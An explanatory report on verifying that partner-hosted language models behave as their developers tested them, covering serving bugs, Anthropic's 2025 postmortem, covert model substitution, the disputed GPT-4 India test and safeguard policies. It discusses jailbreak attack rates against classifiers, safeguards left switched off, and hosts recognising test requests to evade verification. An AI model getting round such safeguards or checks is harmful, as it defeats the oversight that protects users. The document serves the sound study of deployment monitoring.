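# Checking that AI models hosted by partners behave as their developers tested them

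## What does it mean for a hosted model to behave as its developer tested it?

A large language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, plus the software that runs them. The organisation that trained the model, its developer, usually tests it on its own machines before release. The tests measure, for instance, how much the model could help someone build a weapon and how often it refuses harmful requests. Much of the model's use then happens on machines run by other organisations. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell access to models that other firms trained, smaller inference companies download openly published models and rent them out, and banks and government agencies install models in their own data centres. A host is any organisation that runs the model on systems it controls. A hosted deployment is the model plus the software, settings and protections that the host runs around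 it.

A developer's test results apply to a hosted deployment only if that deployment behaves like the one the developer tested. Developers know that a partner's deployment may behave differently. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, committed to documenting how its models would meet its safety criteria even in a partner's environment "that may have a different set of safeguards". To check a hosted deployment, a developer needs a reference deployment to compare it with, meaning a version that it trusts, usually its own.

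### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose a travel company has built a booking assistant on a hosted model, and a customer asks it for a flight to Lisbon on Friday. Most requests go through steps like those below, though the order varies between systems.

The travel company has written a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that its customers normally don't see ("offer refundable fares first"). The host may add its own instructions. The developer controls this text only in its own products, and the text matters for safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A business that builds on the same model through a cloud interface has to write its own safety instructions.

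The host's software then uses a prompt template to join the system prompt, the customer's message and a description of the available tools (here, a flight search) into one text. The template is a fixed layout with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The developer chose that layout in training and, for openly published models, usually supplies it as a file with the weights. The host has to apply it correctly, because a missing marker produces a text unlike those the model was trained on.

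An input classifier may read the request before the model answers. Anthropic trained its classifiers, which are themselves language models, to block a narrow range of dangerous material, at first only material on biological weapons. For a closed model, whose weights are private, the developer typically designs the classifiers and decides which vetted customers to exempt, while whoever operates the service has to keep the classifiers running. For an open-weight model, which anyone can download, the host decides whether to use a classifier at all.

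The weights then turn the text into a score for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The host loads its copy of the developer's weights at some numerical precision. Storing each number in 8 bits instead of 16, a form of quantization, halves the memory the weights need and slightly shifts the scores. With open weights, the host chooses whether to do this.

Software then converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is a setting called the temperature, the usual rule is

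$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If two candidate tokens score 2 and 1, the model picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at temperature $T = 1$ and 88% at $T = 0.5$. The customer can often choose the temperature and similar sampling settings, but the host sets the defaults and limits. An unusual default will therefore make the assistant behave noticeably differently, even with identical weights.

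An output classifier may check the answer as the model generates it and cut it off. Control over this classifier is divided in the same way as for the input classifier. If the answer contains a request to search for flights, a tool-call parser in the host's software must recognise the request and convert it into a structured command. If a stray bracket makes the parser fail, the customer sees an assistant that can't search, even though the model produced a usable request.

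### Same weights, same settings, same behaviour

People who say that a host runs "the same model" may mean that the host has loaded the same weights, that it also runs them with the same settings (template, precision, sampling defaults and parser), or that the whole system, including safeguards, responds to users as the reference deployment would. The developer's safety case depends mostly on the claim about the whole system, and showing that the weights are the same does little to establish that claim.

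A hosted model can have the correct weights and still not behave as its developer tested it. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable 5.1 is on general sale with safeguards that block certain high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted organisations. If a host offering Fable 5.1 to the public left the safeguard classifiers off through a configuration error, a comparison of the weight files would find no difference, but the public would have access to something close to Mythos 5.1.

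Some test results for one model can carry over to another with the same weights. When Anthropic launched the previous pair in June 2026, it measured how readily Mythos 5 deceived or cooperated with misuse, and argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that Fable 5 would score similarly because the underlying model was the same. That seems reasonable for tendencies that come from the weights. It would be a poor argument about which questions get an answer, because a classifier can block the answer whatever the model writes.

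"As its developer tested it" has no meaning until someone specifies which test. Each section of the system card for the 5.1 models states which configuration Anthropic evaluated. Anthropic used Mythos 5.1 to measure underlying capability and Fable 5.1 to match what ordinary users get. A host could reproduce the results for one configuration but not the other.

Some differences are also deliberate. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Claude deployments that run on Azure machines lack code execution and support only the basic versions of web search. An assistant with an older search tool will give different answers, but if the developer has agreed to the difference, it is an authorised variant. Exemptions for vetted customers create more of these variants, sometimes under a single model name, so two customers of the same service can legitimately get different responses to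 the same biology question. A developer that tests through an exempt account may therefore learn very little about the service that ordinary customers get.

### What the developer can reach

How much of this chain the developer can inspect depends on who operates the service, which the cloud's name does not reliably indicate. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* compares two ways that Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Claude. In the Claude Platform on AWS product, Anthropic runs the models, sets the usage limits and processes the prompts, while AWS handles login and billing. In Amazon Bedrock, AWS's own model service, AWS does all of this. New features typically reach Claude Platform on AWS the same day as Anthropic's own interface, but reach Bedrock on Amazon's schedule.

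Who runs the model also varies within Microsoft's catalogue. InfoQ (2026) reports that Microsoft operates OpenAI's models on Azure, while Microsoft states that Anthropic operates the inference (the running of the model) for Claude. Anthropic can therefore review content that its safety systems flag, and it receives the classifiers' scores, but the prompts stay on Azure infrastructure when the customer chooses Azure hosting.

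On Bedrock, by contrast, after a developer delivers a model, AWS makes a deep copy of the developer's software into what AWS's *Data protection* calls a Model Deployment Account. Each developer has one such account in each region, owned and operated by the Bedrock team. Developers have no access to these accounts, so they can't see the logs, customers' prompts or the model's answers. A developer that wants to know how its model behaves on Bedrock has to send the model requests, much as a customer would, or rely on what AWS tells it.

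The rules on logs can change quickly even when the system that serves the model doesn't. According to InfoQ (2026), for every model on Bedrock before Claude Fable 5, the data stayed inside AWS and developers never saw it. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, AWS required customers to opt in to sharing their prompts and outputs with Anthropic, its developer. AWS has since dropped that requirement. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS now keeps Fable traffic for up to 30 days, does the human review that Anthropic requires, and shares none of the content with Anthropic.

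Google Cloud's abuse-monitoring documentation still tells customers that they must share Fable 5 data with Anthropic, and it allows both Google and the developers to run automated investigative tools on the logs of the most capable partner models. Anthropic says in *Covered Models* that its policies for these models "follow the model" to every cloud. That may well be true of how long the data is kept, but who can read it depends on the cloud.

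Developers have much less control over models with open weights. Hosts need no permission beyond the licence, and they can retrain the model as well as reconfigure it. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 safety standard that a model with public weights might be unable to pass the company's own tests of resistance to misuse, because fine-tuning (further training on new examples) can easily remove safeguards. With an isolated or on-premises installation, the developer may know the customer well and have a detailed contract but have no connection to the machine.

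| Arrangement | Query | Log | Update | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-run service inside a partner's cloud (Claude in Microsoft Foundry) | Public interface and the serving software behind it | Its own records, including flagged content and classifier scores | Directly | Directly |
| Cloud-run closed model (Claude in Amazon Bedrock) | Public interface, as a customer | What the host agrees to share; on Bedrock, no prompts or answers | By delivering a version that the host installs | Through the host, as the contract allows |
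| Independently hosted open weights | Public interface, if the host has one | Nothing, unless the host volunteers it | By publishing new weights, which hosts may ignore | No practical means once others hold copies |
| Isolated or on-premises installation | Only with the customer's cooperation | What the customer chooses to export | By shipping a version that the customer installs | Not remotely; a built-in licence expiry is possible |

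The lower rows describe the typical case, and individual contracts will differ. The interfaces grouped under "public interface" also vary in what they return. Some return log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token it chose and sometimes to the runners-up, and are far more informative than text alone. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed eleven services in March 2025 and found that OpenAI and DeepSeek returned log probabilities for the top 20 candidate tokens and Google's Vertex AI for the top 5, while Bedrock and Anthropic returned none.

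### Why one mismatch proves little

A faithful deployment will usually give two different answers to the same request, mainly because the software samples each token at random. A tester can remove that randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software take the highest-scoring token every time. The answers may still differ because the arithmetic behind the scores can come out slightly differently on each run.

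Computers round as they add, so the order of addition matters. If a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. A model's scores are computed from an enormous number of such additions, and their order depends on how the software divides the work across a chip. Hosts process many customers' requests together in batches, and that division can change with the size of the batch, the type of chip, or the version of a software library.

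These tiny discrepancies usually have no visible effect. But when two tokens have almost equal scores, a discrepancy can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different token. The answer to a request can therefore depend on how busy the host was when the request arrived.

A checker therefore has to compare patterns over many answers. Cai and colleagues, who studied hosts that secretly swap in cheaper models, set this up as a statistical test. The starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is that the host is honest:

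$$H_0:\; P_{\text{actual}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{spec}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt drawn from a chosen collection, $y$ is an answer, and the two sides are the probabilities of that answer from the host's system and from the model it promised. The tester collects answers and rejects the assumption if they would be too surprising under it. The test's false-alarm rate is how often it flags a faithful deployment, and its power is how often it flags a deployment that differs.

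Suppose a developer has 100 harmful requests and knows from long experience that its reference deployment wrongly answers 10% of them. It sends all 100 to a host and raises an alarm if the host answers 16 or more. If the requests are treated as independent, a host that matches the reference deployment will reach 16 by chance about 4% of the time, which is the false-alarm rate. A host whose weakened safeguards let it answer 20% will reach 16 about 87% of the time, which is the test's power against that fault. Raising the threshold to 18 lowers the false-alarm rate to 1% and the power to 73%.

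A test's power depends on the size of the fault it is meant to detect. If the host's rate has risen only from 10% to 12%, the original test detects the change 14% of the time. Restoring 87% power with the same 4% false-alarm rate would take about 2,000 requests, so a clean result from a small test is weak evidence against a small fault.

With enough requests, though, a test could flag harmless rounding differences, because the null hypothesis is exact equality and a faithful host using different chips doesn't quite meet it. Before collecting any data, a developer has to decide which differences it has authorised and how large any other difference must be to matter. A rise of two percentage points in the share of weapons questions answered might well matter, while a slight change in the choice of synonyms probably wouldn't.

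## Why do hosted models come to behave differently?

A hosted deployment can differ from the developer's reference deployment because somebody made a mistake, because the host is saving money, or because somebody decided to run something else. The evidence is by far the best for mistakes, perhaps partly because engineers publish accounts of bugs they have fixed, while a host that secretly swaps in a cheaper model has a strong incentive not to disclose it.

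### A serving bug: Kimi K2 on vLLM

Kimi K2 is an open-weight model from Moonshot AI with a reputation for reliable tool calls. vLLM is an open-source program that many hosts use to run models. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer trying to get Kimi K2's published weights to perform as well on vLLM as they do on Moonshot's own service. The engineer used Moonshot's public test set of 4,000 requests, about a third of which lead to a tool call when Moonshot runs the model.

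Moonshot's service made 1,286 successful tool calls, and none were malformed. The first vLLM run made 218, although it used the weights Moonshot had published. The engineer traced most of the shortfall to three faults in the software that processes text entering and leaving the model.

The most damaging fault was in the prompt template. Moonshot's template function has an optional argument, `add_generation_prompt`, which adds a marker at the end of the prompt to open the assistant's turn. The function didn't list this argument by name but accepted it through a catch-all for extra arguments. As a security measure, vLLM passes on only the arguments a function lists by name, so it silently dropped this one, and the prompt stopped right after the user's message. Without the marker, the model often continued the conversation as plain text.

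To find this, the engineer ran the template function outside vLLM and sent the finished text to a lower-level interface that accepts raw prompts. Most of the failures disappeared, so the weights were fine and the problem had to be in how vLLM applied the template. Moonshot fixed it by listing the argument explicitly in the files it publishes with the weights.

Another fault appeared only in conversations that already contained a tool call. When an assistant calls a tool without writing anything else, its message text is empty. vLLM converts every message into a standard internal format, which turned the empty text into a list containing one empty piece of text. Moonshot's template could handle only plain text, so it printed the list into the prompt with its brackets and quotation marks. Moonshot rewrote the template to accept both forms.

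The last of the three was in the tool-call parser. Kimi K2 labels each call with an identifier such as `functions.search:2`, and vLLM's parser found the tool's name by splitting the identifier at the full stop. Sometimes the model wrote `search:2` instead, typically because earlier messages in the conversation came from a different system that used that style. Without a full stop, the parser crashed and vLLM discarded an otherwise valid call. Moonshot's own service avoids the problem by rewriting old identifiers into the official form before they reach the model.

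| Run | Tool calls attempted | Successful | Failed validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own service | 1,286 | 1,286 | 0 |
| vLLM, first run | 248 | 218 | 30 |
| vLLM, after the fixes | 1,325 | 1,007 | 318 |

The final figures come from the post's results table. The post's text gives slightly different ones, 971 successful calls and 316 failures. The 4.4-fold improvement reported in the text matches the 971 figure. The two sets of figures may come from different runs. In both sets, about a quarter of the attempted calls still failed.

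According to the engineer, the remaining failures occurred when the model called tools that weren't available. For instance, it might call an image generator that had appeared earlier in the conversation but wasn't included in the current request. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the tokens the model can generate so that it can only name tools in the current request. vLLM had no such component at the time, though Moonshot was working with the vLLM team to add one.

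So the perfect score on Moonshot's own service depended on the Enforcer and the identifier rewriting as well as the weights, and people who downloaded the weights did not get either of these. A host could have followed every published instruction and still fallen well short of the reference deployment. A developer that wants others to reproduce its test results therefore has a reason to publish a full description of the serving system along with the weights.

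A host that monitored only whether requests completed would not have noticed the problem. After the fixes, 3,997 of the 4,000 requests completed, and the outcomes recorded for the broken first run also add up to 3,997.

Hosts and customers also make simpler mistakes, such as using the wrong sampling settings. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot AI says it received frequent reports of odd benchmark scores after releasing a later model, K2 Thinking, and traced a significant portion of them to this mistake. In response, Moonshot enforced a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 on its own interface when the model is in thinking mode. A top-p of 0.95 limits the draw to the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of 95%.

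Subtler discrepancies remained. Moonshot tested a range of outside hosts, found that differences from its own service were "widespread", and released a set of verification tests in response. Moonshot competes with those hosts to sell access to its models, so it has an interest in this finding, and it doesn't say how many of the differences came from each cause. The vLLM case makes the claim easy to believe, though, because any host that ran the same versions of vLLM and the Kimi files would have had the same faults.

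### Faults in the developer's own service

The developer's own deployment can go wrong too. In August and early September 2025, three bugs degraded the answers of several Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives dates for each bug and, for one of them, the share of requests affected on Anthropic's own service, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

| Fault | Anthropic's own service | Amazon Bedrock | Google Vertex AI |
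|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong type of server | From 5 August: 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, 16% in the worst hour (31 August) | From 12 August: at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests | 27 August to 16 September: under 0.0004% of requests |
| Stray characters and syntax errors in answers | 25 August to 2 September; no share given | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Most probable token sometimes dropped | From late August, with fixes on 4 and 12 September; no share given | Unaffected | Unaffected |

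The routing fault sent ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming feature that would allow prompts of up to a million tokens. It affected few requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spreads traffic across its servers made it much more common. Anthropic began rolling out a fix on 4 September and finished on its own service and Vertex AI by 16 September, and on Bedrock by 18 September. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the problem as resolved on 17 September, so a Bedrock customer who relied on the log could have believed the fix was complete a day before it was.

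The second fault came from a configuration error on one type of chip. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a user who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the answer.

A rounding difference, usually harmless, caused the dropped token. Anthropic's software calculated token probabilities at 16-bit precision, but the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip) ran some of the steps at 32 bits because that was faster. As a result, two steps that should have produced the same most probable token sometimes produced different ones, and the software dropped the most probable token. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed this at temperature zero and added a workaround.

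In August 2025 they rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had been hiding a different bug, in a shortcut that finds the most probable tokens without sorting them all exactly. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

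### Why the usual evaluations missed them

Anthropic normally tests changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and spot checks, and releases them to a small group of users first, but none of this caught the bugs. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month because the first complaints looked like normal variation in feedback.

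One reason it gives is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token in the middle of an answer may leave the final result correct. A benchmark that scores only the final result will then miss the fault.

Anthropic also says that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. As an invented example, suppose a model answers 80% of a benchmark's questions correctly, but only 60% when requests go to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the average score drops by 0.16 percentage points. Nobody would notice that drop on a 1,000-question benchmark, where chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, the score would fall by 3.2 points, which is noticeable, but only to someone who ran the benchmark during that hour.

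The benchmark would also have to go through the same routing as customers' requests, because an evaluation sent straight to a particular server can't detect that other requests are going to the wrong one. After the incident, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on "true production systems", and gave the routing error as an example of what this should catch.

The faulty requests were also spread unevenly. Once a conversation had reached the wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the affected period had at least one message misrouted. Some users had persistently poor results while others saw nothing wrong, so their reports seemed to conflict. This tendency for a conversation to stay on one server is also a problem for the statistical tests described earlier, which treat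 each request as independent. A hundred probes sent as one long conversation may all go to the same server, and would then reveal little more about routing than a single probe.

Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. They limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't see the answers they needed to reproduce a bug. Anthropic was investigating its own service, and diagnosis would be harder on a cloud where it can't see any traffic.

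During these weeks Anthropic's own service had more faults than either partner's, and they affected a larger share of requests. If Anthropic had compared Bedrock with its own service on 31 August, it might well have found a difference and blamed Bedrock, even though the fault was mostly in its own service. A developer that uses its live service as the reference deployment has to check that service too, or keep a separate copy that it doesn't change.

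### Saving money

Large models are expensive to run, and customers generally can't see which model produced an answer, so a host can save money by serving a smaller or less precise version at the same price. Cai and colleagues give the example of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model that comes in several sizes. The largest version has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A host that stores them at 8 bits needs 405 gigabytes, and one that quietly serves the 70-billion version needs 140. On chips with 80 gigabytes of memory, holding the weights takes at least eleven chips in the first case, six in the second and two in the third.

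The incentive is probably strongest among companies that rent out open-weight models, since they all sell the same product and compete mainly on price and speed. A large cloud provider that sells a closed model has more to lose, because the developer could end the contract.

A host doesn't have to make the swap on every request. Cai and colleagues describe one that sends a share $p$ of requests to the promised model and the rest to a cheaper one, which gives customers a mixture:

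$$P_{\text{mixed}}(y \mid x) = p \cdot P_{\text{spec}}(y \mid x) + (1-p) \cdot P_{\text{alt}}(y \mid x)$$

If a host sends 30% of requests to a substitute model that costs a fifth as much to run as the promised one, it saves 24% of its computing costs. Sending fewer requests to the substitute reduces the savings, but also the chance that anyone will notice.

Anthropic's routing bug fits the same equation, with $p$ at about 0.992 in early August and 0.84 in the worst hour. Someone who sees only the answers can't tell a routing mistake from a deliberate swap of the same size. Cai and colleagues also mention a case in between, where a host under heavy load sends requests to a less busy variant of the model. The host may mean no harm, but customers still don't get the model they paid for.

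Covert substitution to save money is a reasonable worry, but the sources discussed here give no basis for saying how common it is. Cai and colleagues argue that hosts have an incentive to do it. They test detection methods on substitutions they made themselves and don't identify a commercial host that did it. Moonshot includes a long mathematics test among its checks because short benchmarks can miss damage from quantization, but it names no host that secretly quantized its model. Surveys of commercial services have found deployments whose outputs differ from the reference, though bugs like the ones in vLLM could equally explain the differences.

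Suspicion that providers reduce quality deliberately is easier to find than evidence that they do. In its postmortem, Anthropic explicitly said that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". Its detailed account of the bugs makes this more believable, though outsiders can't check it directly.

The dropped-token bug also shows that saving money and making a mistake can be hard to separate. Anthropic chose the approximate shortcut because it was substantially faster, and expected it to affect only very improbable tokens. It has since switched to the exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency. Similarly, a host may quantize a model to 8 bits, see no change on a few short benchmarks, and honestly believe that its customers lose nothing. If the host discloses that it serves an 8-bit version, it has deceived nobody, but the developer's test results still may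 not apply to that version.

### The disputed test of GPT-4 in India

A host can also decide to run a model that the developer's safety process hasn't cleared. The best-known allegation of this kind concerns Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Microsoft, the two companies set up the processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. The board reviews models above agreed capability thresholds before their first release or "downstream deployment". Microsoft says GPT-4 went through such a review.

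In June 2024 the New York Times published a different account, from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained the then unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft hadn't obtained the board's approval. By his account, the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop the wider launch.

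Microsoft disputed this. Its spokesperson, Frank Shaw, said the Indian tests hadn't used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, defended the company's safety record in general terms but didn't address India in her statement in the article.

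Microsoft did run some kind of test in India. Fortune (2023) reported that users there appeared to have come across the chatbot months before its strange behaviour became international news in February 2023. Microsoft told Semafor at the time that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. Microsoft's statement is consistent with Shaw's denial, but it doesn't establish which model was running two years later.

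Later accounts support Kokotajlo. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, says that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, didn't tell his board. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* describes a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. By that account, Microsoft ran the test against OpenAI's advice.

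These accounts may well rely on some of the same people at OpenAI, so they are weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be. Even so, it seems more likely than not that Microsoft ran GPT-4 in India before the board approved it.

If it did, comparing outputs would not have revealed it, because the model in India could have been an exact copy of the one on OpenAI's machines and every answer could have matched. The complaint is that the model was running at all. It also isn't clear what "the developer" knew. OpenAI's management seems to have known of the test when its directors didn't, so a notice from the host to somebody at the developer may not reach the people responsible for safety.

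### Different causes need different tests

When the problem is an accident, the host usually wants to find it as much as the developer does. The developer can then publish its test requests, let hosts run the tests themselves, and ask for internal details. The vLLM post recommends checking the exact tokens that go into the model, and a host looking for its own bug has no reason to fake those. Good test requests for this purpose focus on inputs and outputs that are easily mishandled, such as conversations with earlier tool calls, empty messages and very long answers. It is hard to test enough cases, because a fault may affect only one type of chip for a week, or fewer than one request in a hundred.

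A published test set is much less useful if the host is deliberately running a reduced model to save money, because the host can recognise the test requests and send only those to the full model. The host's own reports are also weak evidence. The developer needs either test requests that look like ordinary traffic or evidence the host can't alter.

A developer can't send requests to a deployment it doesn't know about. In India, it would have helped to have a record of which model versions the host was running, where, and who had approved each one, and for people at the developer with the authority to object to have access to that record.

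A developer that finds a difference usually won't know what kind of cause is behind it. It can get some evidence by reporting the fault to the host, then testing again with both the original requests and new ones of the same type. If the host has fixed a real bug, results on both sets should improve. If results improve only on the original requests, the host may be recognising the test, or it may have fixed only the reported examples.

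## What do developers check today?

Anthropic and Moonshot AI have both published material on how they check deployments of their models. Anthropic describes checks on safeguards and gives no results for individual hosts. Moonshot publishes test requests, scoring rules and its own service's scores, but none of its checks cover safeguards.

### Anthropic's rule for partners' environments

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. When the company launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) lists what Anthropic had to show to meet that standard. For example, it had to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely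 to get dangerous help consistently, and that it could find and fix new weaknesses quickly. The last item on the list required Anthropic to document how its models would meet all the other criteria in partners' environments too. A matching item covered protecting the weights from theft.

The rule required Anthropic to restrict deployment if it couldn't make the required case. But it called for that case in a document, and a description of a partner's system that is accurate when written can be wrong a month later. The policy also required a process for reviewing how the safeguards performed, which presumably covered partners, but it didn't explicitly require Anthropic to send test requests to a partner's deployment.

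In its launch report, Anthropic summarised how it met the rule, describing its classifiers as consistent across environments and its access controls as uniform. It said two other measures didn't depend on the environment: a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks (prompting techniques that get round the safeguards), and monitoring of public forums and black markets where people might share them. A bounty can expose a weakness in the classifiers' design, which every environment would share, but it won't necessarily expose a faulty installation on one cloud.

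Anthropic also claimed to do offline monitoring (a slower, more thorough review of past traffic) and rapid response to new jailbreaks in every environment, with "some technical implementation differences". It didn't specify the differences. Access to data probably explains some of them, since any review of past conversations on Amazon Bedrock had to happen inside AWS.

Differences in rapid response could matter a good deal, judging by an experiment in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts that outside testers had used to attack its classifiers and split them by date. It had a language model write variations on the earlier half, then trained a new classifier on the results. This reduced the success rate of the later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Creating the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it another hour or two,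 but putting such a classifier into production can take days.

If one cloud installs an update like this three days after another, its customers could spend those days using a deployment about twenty times as vulnerable to the same attacks, even though both clouds run classifiers of the same design. A developer that calls its classifiers "consistent" therefore needs to say whether it means the same design or the same version at the same time.

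Anthropic also committed to checks after launch. It keeps an inventory of its deployed models across "surfaces", the products through which people reach a model, and assesses whether it can still provide classifiers, access controls, monitoring and rapid response on each. It says it continually tests whether these safeguards perform consistently across surfaces. If it learns of a change that could materially weaken its safety case, its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, must investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. The officer also reviews these factors before Anthropic offers an existing model on a new surface.

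Anthropic's October 2024 plans, which are still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), listed "maintaining cross-platform consistency" as a subject for ongoing research. Seven months later, the company said it was testing for this consistency.

The public report describes the consistency tests in one sentence. It doesn't give the number of requests, the frequency of testing, the size of difference that counts as a failure, or any results. The inventory suggests that the tests cover partners' clouds, but this isn't certain. When Anthropic lists the evidence for each of its criteria, it cites the section on ongoing tests only under monitoring. For partners' environments, it cites an internal document, which it withholds "for confidentiality reasons".

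Anthropic has test prompts it could use to compare its own deployment with a partner's. Before the launch, it applied known jailbreak methods to 25 harmful biology questions to produce 10,000 prompts, and its new classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. If a partner's installation blocked only 99% of the same prompts, about 100 would get through instead of 30. Chance would be unlikely to explain that gap, because both deployments would have received identical prompts. Anthropic published the 99.7% figure without breaking it down by environment.

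It is reasonable to keep some of this private, because contracts with cloud companies may forbid disclosure and an attacker could use a table of block rates by cloud to choose which one to try. These reasons seem much weaker for basic facts, such as whether Anthropic has tested each partner's deployment and when it last did so. Without those facts, an outsider can't tell a thorough testing programme from an occasional spot check.

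### What changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said that its capability thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected, and that some safeguards it might need later could be impossible for one company to implement alone. The new policy relies more on disclosure. Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, which it describes as an extension of its May 2025 safeguards report.

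Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has no equivalent of the old rule on partners' environments. Anthropic most likely dropped the rule in the February rewrite, since the changelog doesn't mention its removal in any later version. Anthropic gives no reason specific to partners, but says that it found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future capability levels and now prefers to specify what a developer's argument for safety should establish.

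The policy still partly covers partners' deployments. The Responsible Scaling Officer still reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships. Anthropic also promises that its protections will stay at least as robust as its ASL-3 ones and that its Risk Reports will describe the safeguards on every publicly deployed model. A Risk Report could therefore compare the safeguards on Bedrock with those on Anthropic's own service, but the policy doesn't specifically require this.

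Anthropic may also redact a Risk Report to meet contractual obligations to third parties or to protect confidential business information, though it must disclose that each redaction exists. An outside reviewer would see a much fuller version. Anthropic has to commission such a review only when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for one, or when Anthropic has significantly redacted a report on a model that could, roughly, automate the company's own research.

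The consequences of falling short have also changed. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to restrict deployment if it couldn't show that it met the criteria. Under version 3.4, it must either keep its practices in line with what a Risk Report describes or report noteworthy departures, usually in a later Risk Report. A partner's weakened safeguards might therefore lead to a disclosure in the next report, where version 2.2 would have called for a restriction.

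According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that its bioweapon classifiers didn't run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges with the models.

The gap was in Anthropic's own operation, and it began in the same month that the company said it was testing its safeguards for consistency. Anthropic may not have counted a platform for contractors as a product surface. If so, the tests could have worked as described and still missed the gap, because they would have covered only the surfaces in the inventory. They would also miss a partner's deployment that nobody had added to the inventory.

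### Moonshot's test of tool calls

Anyone can download Moonshot AI's model weights and become a host. Moonshot says in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) that customers had no easy way to check how well a host ran Kimi K2. It released the K2 Vendor Verifier so that they could choose a host "based on performance, not just cost and speed".

EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* is a version of this test for a general evaluation toolkit. It comes with a set of recorded requests, each with descriptions of the available tools. For each request, the set records whether the model called a tool when running on Moonshot's own service and, if so, what the call contained. The tester sends the same requests to a host and compares the model's decisions there with the recorded ones.

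The requests are more demanding than typical benchmark questions. They average about 4,300 characters, and the longest has more than 36,000. In one, a rambling conversation about an image, the model could search the web or fetch a page. On Moonshot's service it answered without doing either, so a host's copy should do the same.

The main score measures how well the host and Moonshot agree on when to call a tool. Let $B$ be the number of requests on which both call a tool, $H$ the number on which only the host does, and $M$ the number on which only Moonshot's service does. The score, called F1, is

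$$F_1 = \frac{2B}{2B + H + M}$$

Suppose a tester sends ten requests. Moonshot's service called a tool on requests 1 to 4, and the host calls one on requests 2 to 5. Both call a tool on three requests, and each calls one on a request where the other doesn't. F1 is $6/(6+1+1) = 0.75$, just above the rough pass mark of 0.73 that EvalScope takes from Moonshot's instructions. If the host had also missed request 2, the score would have been $4/(4+1+2) = 0.57$, well below the pass mark.

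F1 leaves out the requests on which neither service calls a tool. This matters because only about 32% of the requests in the original K2 test led to a tool call on Moonshot's own service. A host that never called a tool would still agree with Moonshot on the other 68%, but its F1 would be zero. A host that called tools as often as Moonshot does, but at random, would have an F1 of about 0.32.

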